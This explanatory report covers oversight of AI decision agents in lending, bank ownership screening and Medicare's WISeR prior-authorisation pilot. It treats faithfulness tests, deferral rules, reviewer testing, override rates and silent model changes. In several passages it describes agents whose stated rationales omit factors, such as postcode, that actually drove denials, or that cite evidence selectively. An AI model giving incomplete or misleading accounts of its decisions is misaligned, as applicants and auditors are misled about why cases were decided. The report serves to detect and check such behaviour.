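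Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025), in *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, tried feature attribution on loans to small businesses. They trained five language models to read a short financial report and choose "fund" or "reject". The best, Llama 3 8B, reached an F1 of 0.82. They then used SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients to colour the words of each report, red if they pushed towards rejection and green if they pushed towards funding. LIME fits a simple model to the language model's behaviour around a single case, while integrated gradients works from the language model's internal calculations.

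Three experts rated the coloured reports as poor, moderate, good or excellent, using 70 samples over three rounds. Their ratings agreed most closely for SHAP. This is little evidence of quality, because the experts would also agree perfectly if they all rated an explanation "poor".

The study also proposes a stability test, in which the developer rewords a report without changing its meaning, recalculates each word's score, and averages the changes in score. If the method highlights "overdraft" in one version and "Tuesday" in the other, nobody should rely on it. The published formula appears to contain a mistake. It adds the average change to the experts' agreement to produce an overall rating, so a less stable explanation would rate higher. Subtracting the average change instead would correct this.

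A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. A method that coloured the word "loss" red in every report would be stable and would probably please the experts, even if the word had no effect on the model's label. To find out whether it has an effect, the lender has to change the word and see what happens to the label.

### Changing one fact and running the case again

In a counterfactual test, the lender changes one fact in the file, leaves the rest alone and runs the case again. If the agent denies a loan to an applicant who earns 24,000 a year but approves it when the income is changed to 28,000, income made a difference in that case. The lender can then look for the turning point by trying values in between, each of which needs several runs. If the agent still denies the loan at 26,000 but approves it at 27,000, the income needed for approval is somewhere between those two figures.

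Asking the model what would have changed its decision could save this work. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. In one task, the models predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. The team collected each model's answer for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where the answer changed.

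When the team asked for any change that would reverse the answer, the models' suggestions worked 97 per cent of the time on the income task, but they were usually much larger than necessary. On house prices, o3 often suggested the biggest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the team asked for the smallest such change, only 36 per cent of the suggestions on the income task reversed the answer. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact minimum 15 per cent of the time. An applicant who followed one of the failed suggestions could earn the extra money, apply again and be refused again.

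In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own labels. Each doubling of a model's size raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Reversing a review's label may only require replacing "dreadful" with "delightful", but an edited number has to fall on the correct side of a precise boundary.

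Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to name the key reasons for its label before making the edit. The edits then came closer to the words people had marked as important, but the models became less likely to reverse their own labels. A builder who adjusts the prompt until the explanations look sensible could be making such reversals less likely without knowing it.

The lender can use the model's suggestion as a first guess, but it should tell the applicant only what a rerun has confirmed. For the rerun, the lender has to change the income everywhere it appears in the file, including the payslip.

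### Two hundred denials

In a hypothetical case, a lender's agent denies 200 loans and gives low income as the reason each time. When the lender raises the income in each file to just above the minimum in its written criteria, the agent approves 60 of the loans. When the lender restores the original incomes and changes only the postcode, to one where most applicants are approved, the agent approves 50.

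The lender can't add the two numbers and say that it has explained 110 denials, because some files may appear in both groups. It has to compare the results file by file. Suppose 20 files reverse under either change:

| What reverses the denial | Files | What the lender may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Only the higher income | 40 | Income made the difference, as the rationale claimed. |
| Only the new postcode | 30 | The postcode made a difference that the rationale left out, and earning enough to meet the limit would not have helped. |
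| Either change | 20 | Income made a difference, but so did the postcode, which the rationale left out. |
| Neither change | 110 | Something else may have been enough for a denial. |

A rationale can cite a genuine ground even if changing that ground doesn't reverse the decision, so the 60 reversals don't mean that 30 per cent of the rationales were faithful and the rest false. For example, an applicant may have a low income and heavy debts, either of which is enough for a denial. Raising the income alone changes nothing. A rationale that cites only income is incomplete rather than false, because the applicant should have heard about the debts as well. The lender can investigate the 110 files by changing income and debts together.

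The numbers also don't show that income matters more than the postcode, because a larger rise in income might have reversed 90 denials and a different postcode might have reversed 10.

As in the name test, the lender has to allow for labels that change by chance. It started with denials only, so every such change will look like a reversal. If 12 of the 200 files become approvals when the lender reruns them unchanged, chance may explain up to about a dozen of the 50 postcode reversals. If 45 become approvals, the test gives almost no evidence that postcode affects the decisions.

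If only 12 do, the postcode is almost certainly affecting decisions. If the lender's criteria don't mention location, this breaches its policy, and the agent didn't disclose it in its rationales. But the result doesn't establish racial discrimination, because postcodes are associated with rents, incomes and ethnicity, and the agent may have responded to any of these. The lender can test further by changing names and by comparing error rates between groups. It should also give some approved applicants the postcodes of denied ones, to see whether the effect works in both directions.

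The lender can try to fix this by removing the postcode before the agent sees the file. It then has to rerun the cases to check that this worked, because an employer's address or a school's name may reveal the same information.

### Citing the evidence and the criterion

For each label, the bank can require the agent to cite the criterion number, the document and page, the exact passage, and any figures used. For Tarn Valley, the agent would cite the ownership criterion, the line in the application showing Ostrey Holdings' 40 per cent stake, and the registry entry showing that Pell owns 70 per cent of Ostrey.

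Ordinary code can check much of this, including whether the criterion exists, whether the passages appear word for word in the documents, and whether 0.70 × 0.40 is 0.28. An invented clause, like those OpenAI warns about, would fail these checks. The investigator then only has to judge whether the registry outweighs the accountant's letter.

An agent can cite real evidence selectively. If it cites the registry but omits the letter, every check still passes. The bank can reduce this risk by also requiring the agent to cite the strongest evidence against the label or state that it found none.

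Citations are probably the most useful explanation for Marsh and the investigator, but they don't prove to the auditor that the cited evidence affected the decision. To test this, the auditor can remove the cited registry entry from the file, block the agent from fetching it again, and rerun the case. If the flag disappears, the entry mattered. If the flag remains, the agent either had a second ground for it or cited evidence it didn't need.

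### Building the decision from questions

All the methods described so far are attempts to explain a decision after the agent has made it. The alternative is to build the decision from small steps that explain it. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question or the final label. In 2025, *ACT* introduced the Agentic Classification Tree, in which the questions are in plain language and a language model answers them from text.

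The software learns the questions from labelled cases. In one test, the cases were symptom descriptions, half from patients with tuberculosis and half from patients with allergic sinusitis. The software begins with the neutral question "Does this example belong to the positive class?" That question doesn't define the positive class, so the model's first answers are close to guesses.

The software then measures how well the question separated the cases, using Gini impurity. For each group, this equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the labels. A group split evenly between two labels has an impurity of 0.5, and a group with a single label has 0. For example, if half of 100 cases are tuberculosis, a question might put 60 cases in the "yes" group, 45 of them with tuberculosis, and 40 in the "no" group, 5 of them with tuberculosis. The impurity is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375 for the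 first group and 1 − (0.125² + 0.875²) = 0.219 for the second. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.31, well below the 0.5 before the split.

Next, the language model reads up to 50 correctly sorted and 50 wrongly sorted cases from each group and describes what distinguishes them. Another call uses these descriptions and the impurity to criticise the question, and a tool called TextGrad rewrites it. The new question must be answerable with yes or no, can't contain vague words such as "might", and may use "and" or "or" at most twice. After 10 or 20 rounds, the software keeps the question with the lowest impurity.

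In the tuberculosis example, the neutral question had an impurity of 0.495. A question about severe symptoms such as coughing up blood, weight loss or high fever lowered it to 0.470, and one about coughing up blood alone lowered it to 0.468. These gains are small and most of the sorting has to come from further questions, so the software repeats the process within the "yes" and "no" groups, usually to a depth of three or four questions. It then gives each final group the label that most of its training cases have.

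The team compared the tree with six other methods. Three prompt a language model directly: step-by-step reasoning; DSPy, which selects worked examples for the prompt; and TextGrad, which rewrites a single prompt. In the fourth, a language model tags each text with concepts and an ordinary tree sorts the tags. The last two, a decision tree and a set of rules called RuleFit, use only word frequencies. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four small models for the methods that use a language model. The last row shows the larger of two tree settings.

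| Method | Tuberculosis | Spam | Jailbreak prompts | Departing bank customers | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.3 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 49.8 | 94.1 |
| DSPy | 65.1 | 97.2 | 90.4 | 54.1 | 95.2 |
| TextGrad | 64.4 | 96.3 | 91.4 | 53.4 | 94.7 |
| Concept tags and a tree | 64.7 | 73.0 | 75.1 | 55.8 | 58.1 |
| Word-frequency tree | 78.8 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 63.2 | 66.8 |
| RuleFit | 80.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 63.0 | 75.2 |
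| Agentic Classification Tree | 72.8 | 99.0 | 93.4 | 65.2 | 95.1 |

On average, the tree was 4.7 points more accurate than DSPy and 5.1 more than TextGrad, although both of those started with a description of the task and the tree did not. The tree's readable questions therefore did not make it less accurate than prompting. RuleFit beat the tree's average on tuberculosis and on jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules), but the tree beat RuleFit on both when it used GPT-4.1 Mini, the best of the four models, scoring 82.3 and 98.8 per cent. RuleFit's rules are also hard to explain, such as one that tests whether the weight of the word "nasal" is at most 0.238.

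The tree is still not ready for high-stakes decisions. On average, it was wrong in more than a quarter of cases in the tuberculosis task, and it was right about 65 per cent of the bank's customers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team checked the tree's tuberculosis questions against medical sources and found that they covered five of the symptoms listed there, including fever and weight loss, but missed four others, such as chest pain.

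A tree is still attractive for explanation because code, not the model, turns the answers into a label. An applicant can see the three or so questions that decided the case and dispute one of the answers. A reviewer can answer the same questions from the file. An auditor can be certain that those answers produced the label, which no rationale can guarantee.

But the auditor doesn't know what produced the answers. The applicant's postcode could still influence the model's answer to whether their income is stable, so the auditor has to run the counterfactual tests on each question. A tree trained on old decisions will also copy any bias in them. A lender that already has written criteria can avoid copying that bias by writing the questions itself.

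### Human reasons

Loan officers can also rationalise their decisions. An officer who dislikes an applicant's accent can write "low income" on the form and even believe that was the reason. It may seem unfair to require proof that an agent's explanations are faithful when nobody requires this of the officer.

Some evidence suggests that agents' self-reports are less closely related to their behaviour than people's are. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared 764 people with 800 agents built on Llama 3.3 70B in a game where pairs chose how much risk to take and then divided the credit or blame. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing also claimed less undue credit afterwards (a correlation of −0.25). The link was weaker in the agents (−0.15) and was no longer significant after the team controlled for the distance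 between the partners' choices. The study tested only one model in one game, and the human correlation is also modest, so it can't settle the argument.

Careful institutions don't simply accept an officer's stated reason for a decision. On appeal, a panel reads the file to see whether the evidence supports that reason, and it may ask whether the officer approved other people with the same income. An agent should have to pass the same tests of evidence and consistency.

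Agents are easier to test for consistency than loan officers, who can't forget an applicant they have refused. Before using an agent on real applicants, a lender can have it judge 200 old files twice in an afternoon, with a different postcode the second time and no memory of the first decision.

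## Deciding which cases people review, and testing the reviewers

A lender would gain little from an agent if a person redid every decision, so it has to choose which cases people review. It can do this by comparing the expected cost of accepting the agent's label with that of deferring to a reviewer. Suppose the agent has a chance p of being wrong about a case, and an error costs C. Accepting the label then costs p × C on average. If a review costs r and the reviewer is wrong in a share h of cases, deferring costs r + h × C on average. The lender should defer when p × C is greater than r + h × C, or equivalently, when p is greater than h + r / C.

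If an error costs 1,000, a review costs 20 and reviewers are wrong 4 per cent of the time, a review is worthwhile when the agent's chance of being wrong is above 6 per cent (0.04 + 20/1,000). At 10 per cent, accepting the agent's label costs 100 on average, while a review costs 60 once the reviewers' own errors are included. At 5 per cent, accepting the label costs 50 and a review still costs 60. Raising the cost of an error to 10,000 lowers the threshold only to 4.2 per cent. It can't fall below 4 per cent, because reviewers would then be wrong more often than the agent, and even a free review would add errors.

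False positives and missed flags usually have different consequences, so flags and clears need separate review thresholds. When the bank ran its agent over 10,000 customers, 490 of the 670 flags (73 per cent) were wrong, so a person should review every flag. Only 20 of the 9,330 clears (0.2 per cent) were wrong, so hardly any individual clear would justify a review.

The hard part is estimating p for a particular case. The bank can use the error rate it measured on similar cases in its reference set, such as customers owned through trusts or files whose label changed between runs. This is a better estimate than the agent's stated confidence, which is a poor guide unless the bank has checked its calibration.

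A confident agent may still need a reviewer. In Tiered Agentic Oversight, the medical system from the first section, agents at three levels pass cases upwards and can ask for a clinician. Kim and colleagues found that agents were often highly confident when they did so. Most of the requests made with more than 90 per cent confidence were for cases the agent had rated as high or critical risk. This is consistent with the deferral rule, which, with the same reviewers, justifies reviewing a case with an 8 per cent chance of an error that costs 50,000 but not one with a 30 per cent chance of an error that costs 50.

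### When reviewers run out of time

The rule assumes that a reviewer is always free. Suppose the lender has 1,000 cases a week, and its reviewers have time for 130.

| Chance that the agent is wrong | Cases | Average saving from a review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | −40 |
| 5% | 150 | −10 |
| 8% | 120 | 20 |
| 12% | 80 | 60 |
| 20% | 40 | 140 |
| 40% | 10 | 340 |

With unlimited time, the lender would defer the 250 cases above 6 per cent. With time for only 130, it should defer those with the largest savings, which are the cases at 12 per cent and above. This moves the threshold from 6 per cent to somewhere between 8 and 12. To reflect this in the formula, the lender adds a charge for scarce time to the cost of each review. A charge of 40, for example, gives a threshold of 0.04 + 60 / 1,000, or 10 per cent.

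The shortage also costs the lender 2,400 a week, because 120 cases that would each have saved 20 go unreviewed. Those savings are net of review costs, so hiring another reviewer at the same rate would be worthwhile.

If some cases take longer to review than others, the lender should rank all cases by the saving per minute of review. A ten-minute review that saves 60 is a better use of time than a forty-minute review that saves 140.

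The figure of 4 per cent does not account for differences between reviewers or for changes in the same reviewer from day to day. Learning-to-defer methods use past decisions to estimate how likely the model and the available reviewers are to be wrong about a given case. Some, such as DeCCaF and FALCON, also model reviewers' workload or fatigue.

The best reviewer can't take every case because each reviewer's workload is limited. Suppose the bank has 50 files on trusts and 50 on ordinary companies, and two investigators, Ruth and Imran, who can each review 50. Ruth is wrong on 2 per cent of trust files and 4 per cent of company files. Imran is wrong on 10 per cent of trust files and 5 per cent of company files. Ruth is better at both, but she should take the trusts because her advantage is larger there. The bank can then expect 3.5 errors, compared with 7 if they swap.

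Fatigue raises a reviewer's threshold. If Imran's error rate on company files rises from 5 to 9 per cent late in the day, his threshold rises from 7 to 11 per cent. A break that restored his concentration would then save 40 per file, twice the cost of a review.

Individual error rates are hard to estimate fairly. The bank needs files with known answers, and if it gives Ruth all the difficult ones, she may look worse than Imran. If the threshold for human review changes with the length of the queue, an applicant who would get a review on a quiet Tuesday might not get one on a busy Friday. To avoid this, the bank can require human review for certain cases, such as all refusals, and let them wait when the queue is long.

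### Routing as a decision

Choosing who gets a review can itself harm people, and US health insurers are now involved in a dispute over this. In a 2024–25 survey by state insurance regulators, 84 per cent of health insurers reported using AI for sensitive processes such as prior authorisation and fraud detection, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, and Cigna and Aetna take a similar position, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*.

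Insurers say the software either approves a request or passes it to a clinician, so a software error can't lead to a refusal unless the clinician agrees. Straightforward requests also get a faster answer. The design is sensible, and the earlier prior-authorisation example also used it.

Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that the insurers' claim is technically true, but she objects that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". She adds that doctors no longer check a random sample of the requests that the software approves, and instead see the ones it held back. Her company works for the providers whose requests insurers refuse, so she isn't neutral, but her argument doesn't depend on her neutrality.

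Suppose two clinics each send an insurer 1,000 requests, all of which deserve approval. The software holds back 100 requests from the first clinic and 400 from the second for clinicians to review. The clinicians wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the requests they see from each clinic, so five patients lose their treatment at the first clinic and 20 at the second. Clinicians made all of these refusals, but patients at the second clinic were four times as likely to be refused because the software sent four times as many of their requests to review.

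Sutter wants insurers to reveal what their software looks for and to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for requests that went to clinicians and requests that didn't. These figures would help, but they can't show whether the software holds back too many requests. It is supposed to hold back weaker ones, so the rates would differ even if it worked well. A better test is to send a small random share of all requests to clinicians who don't know what the software would have done. If the clinicians approve nearly all the requests the software would have held back, it is holding back too many.

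### WISeR, the Medicare pilot

Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has traditionally made little use of prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a pilot, called WISeR, that requires prior authorisation for a list of procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies assess the requests with the help of AI. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

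The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, published the terms in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). A clinician with relevant expertise has to review every refusal, but not approvals. Doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like. They may also treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then examines the claim before Medicare pays it.

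CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. It audits their decisions and cuts the payment for poor quality, but only by 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. A company that used wrongful refusals to prevent 20 per cent more spending, and lost 10 per cent of its payment rate, would still earn 8 per cent more. However, the companies earn nothing on refusals that an appeal reverses, and CMS can demand corrective action. It sent such demands, or requests for information, to at least four of the six companies within three months, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

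The records that EFF released in September 2026 show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request was pending for 83 days. In Washington, nearly 100 patients of one university health system were waiting for injections because of the pilot, according to a senator's report cited in KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

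A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose procedures it considered prone to waste. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* describes a process that compares each patient's clinical documents with Medicare's coverage criteria.

Some decisions about which requests to review had little to do with patients' needs. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS has also planned a "gold card" that would exempt doctors from prior authorisation if at least 90 per cent of their requests had passed. Whether a patient's treatment was reviewed would then depend partly on the doctor's record.

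PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health approved about 62 per cent of requests in Texas on first submission and 84 per cent after physician review. If these figures describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that had failed at first, or 58 per cent. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot, quotes Cohere in *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* as saying that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". The figures are compatible with this, and they suggest that the physicians weren't simply agreeing with the software. But 22 of every 100 patients had to wait for their eventual approval. Some first submissions may have failed only because a document was missing, so 62 per cent isn't necessarily the software's own approval rate.

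In the first study of the pilot's effects, published in the medical journal JAMA in October, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to other states and the remaining procedures by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The drop in injections shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second, while the drop in other procedures barely changed, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. Procedures that CMS considered but did not include showed no real drop, which is good evidence that the approval requirement caused the decline.

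Neprash says the study can't show whether the care patients lost was wasteful or necessary. It also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval, which deters some doctors even without AI. To find out whether the companies refuse the right requests, CMS would need independent clinicians to judge a random sample of both refusals and approvals.

Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot in the summer but lost on a party-line vote, and CMS still plans to expand it, according to TechTarget. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, published over 800 further pages of records and called for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions. EFF also argues that having a clinician confirm refusals is probably not enough, because it only works if the clinician has the time to evaluate a request and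 the authority to overrule the software.

### What people do with a recommendation

Research on automation gives some support to EFF's doubt. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents pushes people out of the loop because it erodes the attention and skill that reviewers need. People who must approve step after step stop reading closely. Reviewers are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring.

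Explanations can add to the problem. The paper cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. An agent that cites the registry for every flag may therefore make investigators more trusting but no more careful, and its citations help only if someone opens them.

Experience gives reviewers only limited protection against trusting an agent too much. Experienced software developers who supervised coding agents tended to assume that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Skills also fade with disuse. In 1983 Bainbridge called this the irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. An investigator who has spent two years confirming flags may be slow to trace an owner from scratch, and a new recruit may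 never learn how.

Much of this evidence comes from chatbots and coding agents, whose users face long and varied output. A bank investigator checks one label against a few documents and a written criterion, which is easier to do well but more repetitive, so attention may fade faster. Mitchell and colleagues want to improve conditions for reviewers, not remove the reviewers. They also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight affects later training. For example, if a bank trained its agent on labels that investigators had approved without reading, the agent would learn its own mistakes as correct answers.

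Kim and colleagues report a more favourable result. In their study with clinicians, adding expert feedback to the agents' work raised accuracy in medical triage (sorting patients by urgency) from 40 to 60 per cent. But the same system, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62 per cent without clinicians on the team's main triage test, so the size of the gain probably depends a good deal on the cases and the model.

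A net gain in accuracy also doesn't show how well people catch bad advice. Accuracy would rise from 40 to 60 per cent if clinicians corrected 20 of 100 answers and spoiled none, or if they corrected 35 and spoiled 15. An operator needs to know both how many answers the clinicians corrected and how many they spoiled. In the second case, it could look for what misled them into changing 15 right answers.

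### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The bank can test directly whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting some in their queue. It takes files whose correct labels it already knows, attaches a wrong label and a plausible rationale to each, and mixes them with the normal cases. Suppose it plants 50 wrong labels and the reviewers catch 15, or 30 per cent. If the agent mislabels 5 per cent of cases and people review every case, reviewers who catch errors at that rate will miss 70 per cent of them, and the error rate will fall only to 3.5 per cent.

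With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43 per cent, so the final error rate would be between about 2.9 and 4.1 per cent. Even a catch rate of 43 per cent is far below what managers usually assume, which is that a person will catch nearly everything.

The bank should also test whether reviewers change correct labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and reviewers correct 15 of them, leaving 35 errors. If they also change 1 per cent of the 950 correct labels, they add nine or ten errors, which cancels nearly two-thirds of the benefit of the review and brings the final error rate to about 4.5 per cent.

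A low catch rate also reduces the value of deferring a case to a reviewer. At a 10 per cent chance of agent error, a review by someone who is wrong 4 per cent of the time saves a net 40. If the reviewer instead catches 30 per cent of the agent's errors and never overturns a correct decision, the review prevents 30 in error costs but costs 20, for a net saving of 10. The lender might do better to spend the money on improving the agent or the review.

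The test's usefulness depends on the errors in it. An absurd label, such as a flag on a customer with one shareholder and a complete file, is too easy to catch. The best material is the agent's own past mistakes, with the rationales it wrote at the time. The bank should include both wrong flags and wrong clears, and errors of different kinds: a misread percentage, a criterion applied to the wrong person, a letter the agent never opened. Reviewers may catch most of the arithmetic mistakes but almost none of the errors caused by documents the agent didn't open, because nothing in the rationale points to those documents.

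Planted errors should also be rare. If one file in five is a test, reviewers will be more alert than usual, and the result will overstate how well they normally catch errors. At two tests per 100 files, 50 tests take 2,500 files, which may be several months of work. The bank should tell reviewers that it runs such tests but not which files are tests. Old, closed files are the safest choice, and the software must stop any test label from reaching a real customer's account.

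Test results are more useful for finding out which errors all the reviewers miss than for ranking them. If 50 tests are split among ten reviewers, each sees about five, and the difference between catching one error and catching three is mostly luck.

### Why override rates mislead

Planted errors take work to prepare, so many organisations will prefer to count how often reviewers overrule the agent instead. In this hypothetical example, four reviewers each see 1,000 cases, and the agent is wrong in 50 of them.

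| Reviewer | Wrong labels corrected | Correct labels spoiled | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 5% | 90 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 1.5% | 35 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |

A and B both agree with the agent 95 per cent of the time, but A removes every error while B leaves almost twice as many as the agent made. A manager who treats C's overrides as a count of the agent's mistakes will put the agent's error rate at 1.5 per cent, when it is 5 per cent.

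The same problem affects comparisons over time. If overrides fall from 5 to 2 per cent after six months, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. In Texas, the physicians approved a high share of the requests that had failed at first. They may have been careful, the software may have held back too many requests, or doctors may have sent in the missing documents.

An override rate of zero is more informative. If the bank knows its agent is wrong in about 5 per cent of cases and a reviewer has overruled none of the last 1,000, the review has almost certainly failed. The officials who cancelled humanities grants could not name one they had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT, and the judge concluded that their review had failed.

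### Designing the review

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the agent's label. The investigator reads the Tarn Valley file, records "flag" or "clear", and only then opens the agent's answer. If the two answers differ, the investigator explains the final choice. This takes longer than checking a finished rationale, so the bank might reserve it for its costliest cases and a random tenth of the rest. The agent can still influence the investigator's judgment, because it chose most of the evidence in the file.

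Reviewers therefore need the source documents and a way to search for more. An investigator who sees only "R. Pell holds 28 per cent" needs the registry to check that figure and look for a transfer the agent missed.

A realistic workload does more to ensure careful review than a minimum time per case, which is easy to impose but which reviewers can meet by waiting without reading. If a file takes 15 minutes to read, a reviewer with a target of 60 files a day would need 15 hours, and a minimum time wouldn't change that. The bank can still record review times, because 40 approvals in ten minutes are a clear sign that nobody read the files.

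Reviewers have to be able to overrule the agent in practice. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, tired reviewers will agree. Both choices should take about the same effort, so the bank could ask for one sentence of evidence either way. Reviewers also shouldn't lose money or standing when they overrule the agent. WISeR is weak on this point, because the companies that profit from prevented spending also run the clinicians' reviews.

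The deferral rule won't select cleared cases for review, so the bank also needs a person to check a random sample of them. If an investigator checks 300 and finds no errors, the true error rate among cleared cases could still be as high as 1 per cent. At the bank's actual rate of 0.2 per cent, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about half the time.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and actively preserving their skills. The bank could give each investigator a few files a month with no label, no rationale and no evidence gathered in advance. Some of these files should have known answers, so the bank can check whether its investigators are still wrong only 4 per cent of the time.

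## Detecting changes in the cases, the criteria and the model

In the agent's first month, the bank's investigators overturned 73 per cent of its flags, as the tests had predicted. Six months later they overturn 80 per cent. At least four changes could explain the increase. The bank may be attracting more honest companies with complicated ownership. The official limit may have risen to 30 per cent while the agent still applies 25 per cent. The investigators may have become more lenient, or the model's supplier may have changed the model.

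The wrong remedy can cause new errors. For example, if the bank rewrites its criteria to compensate for a change in the model, the new criteria will be wrong as soon as the supplier reverses that change. To tell whether the cases, the criteria or the model changed, the bank needs an anchor set, a part of the reference set whose cases and labels never change.

| What changed | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
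| The cases | New files differ from old ones, for example more trusts, but labels on the anchor set stay the same | Have people label a random sample of new files and compare it with the reference set |
| The official rule | A law or policy has a new version with a date; disputes cluster near the old limit | Run the same files under the old and new text |
| People's idea of the criteria | Reviewers overturn labels they used to accept | Give reviewers files they labelled months ago, without the old labels |
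| The model | Labels change on files that have not changed | Rerun the anchor set with the same configuration and saved evidence |

Two of these changes can happen in the same month, so one positive test doesn't rule out the others.

### Changes by the provider

A provider can replace a model's weights, safety policies or servers without changing the address or version name that customers use, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other possible changes, including hidden instructions and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. In March 2023, developers reported that GPT-4 was following instructions differently and writing code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that such changes take between a day and several weeks to detect. Alarms that count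 failed requests don't detect them, because the altered model still answers every request.

These changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes how to detect them cheaply by sending a tiny prompt every hour and recording the probabilities the model gives to the next piece of text. The team tracked 189 model services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because anyone can download the weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

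The check works only if the provider discloses the probabilities, and it can't show whether any of the bank's labels changed. If it detects a change, that is a good reason to run the anchor set early. Auditors also face a problem, because the model named in the bank's compliance documents may no longer be the one that labels its customers. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes this as a weakened link between published evaluations and deployed systems.

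### Criteria drift

People's standards can change without anyone deciding to change them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) used the term "criteria drift" for the change in people's idea of the right criteria as they look at more cases and outputs. They spent up to 40 minutes watching each of nine people who had built products with language models. Most worked on a task in which GPT-3.5 picked up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described them. The participants wrote criteria and marked answers good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen searched for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

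The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked those criteria out by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two of them first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after more grading they wanted to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns.

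Grading also revealed that participants interpreted the same criterion differently. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but one participant thought it ruled out extracting Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the symbol and so worked only for the second participant.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, and compare them to legal standards that courts keep refining. Their study can't establish this because it had nine participants, short sessions and mostly one task. Criteria are probably less likely to change for a bank with a numerical ownership limit than for someone judging descriptions of tweets.

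### Refinement or overfitting

Investigators may change their criteria because they understand the task better or because they have seen too much of one model's output. An investigator labelling the bank's reference files who finds a hidden partner with an option to buy 30 per cent of a company might sensibly decide that options should count. But if the investigator starts to treat many directorships as evidence of ownership because the agent's rationales keep mentioning them, the criteria are adapting to the agent.

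In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten ordinary users and five language models to write criteria for judging answers to nutrition or algebra questions. Each wrote the criteria after reading only the question, then revised them after reading three models' answers.

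Some revisions corrected real faults, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. But the three groups' criteria also became more alike, often because the groups were describing features of the answers they had just read. After an answer opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, for example, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say this straight away. The language models were the most worrying group because they described what was in the answers but added no criteria for what was missing or wrong.

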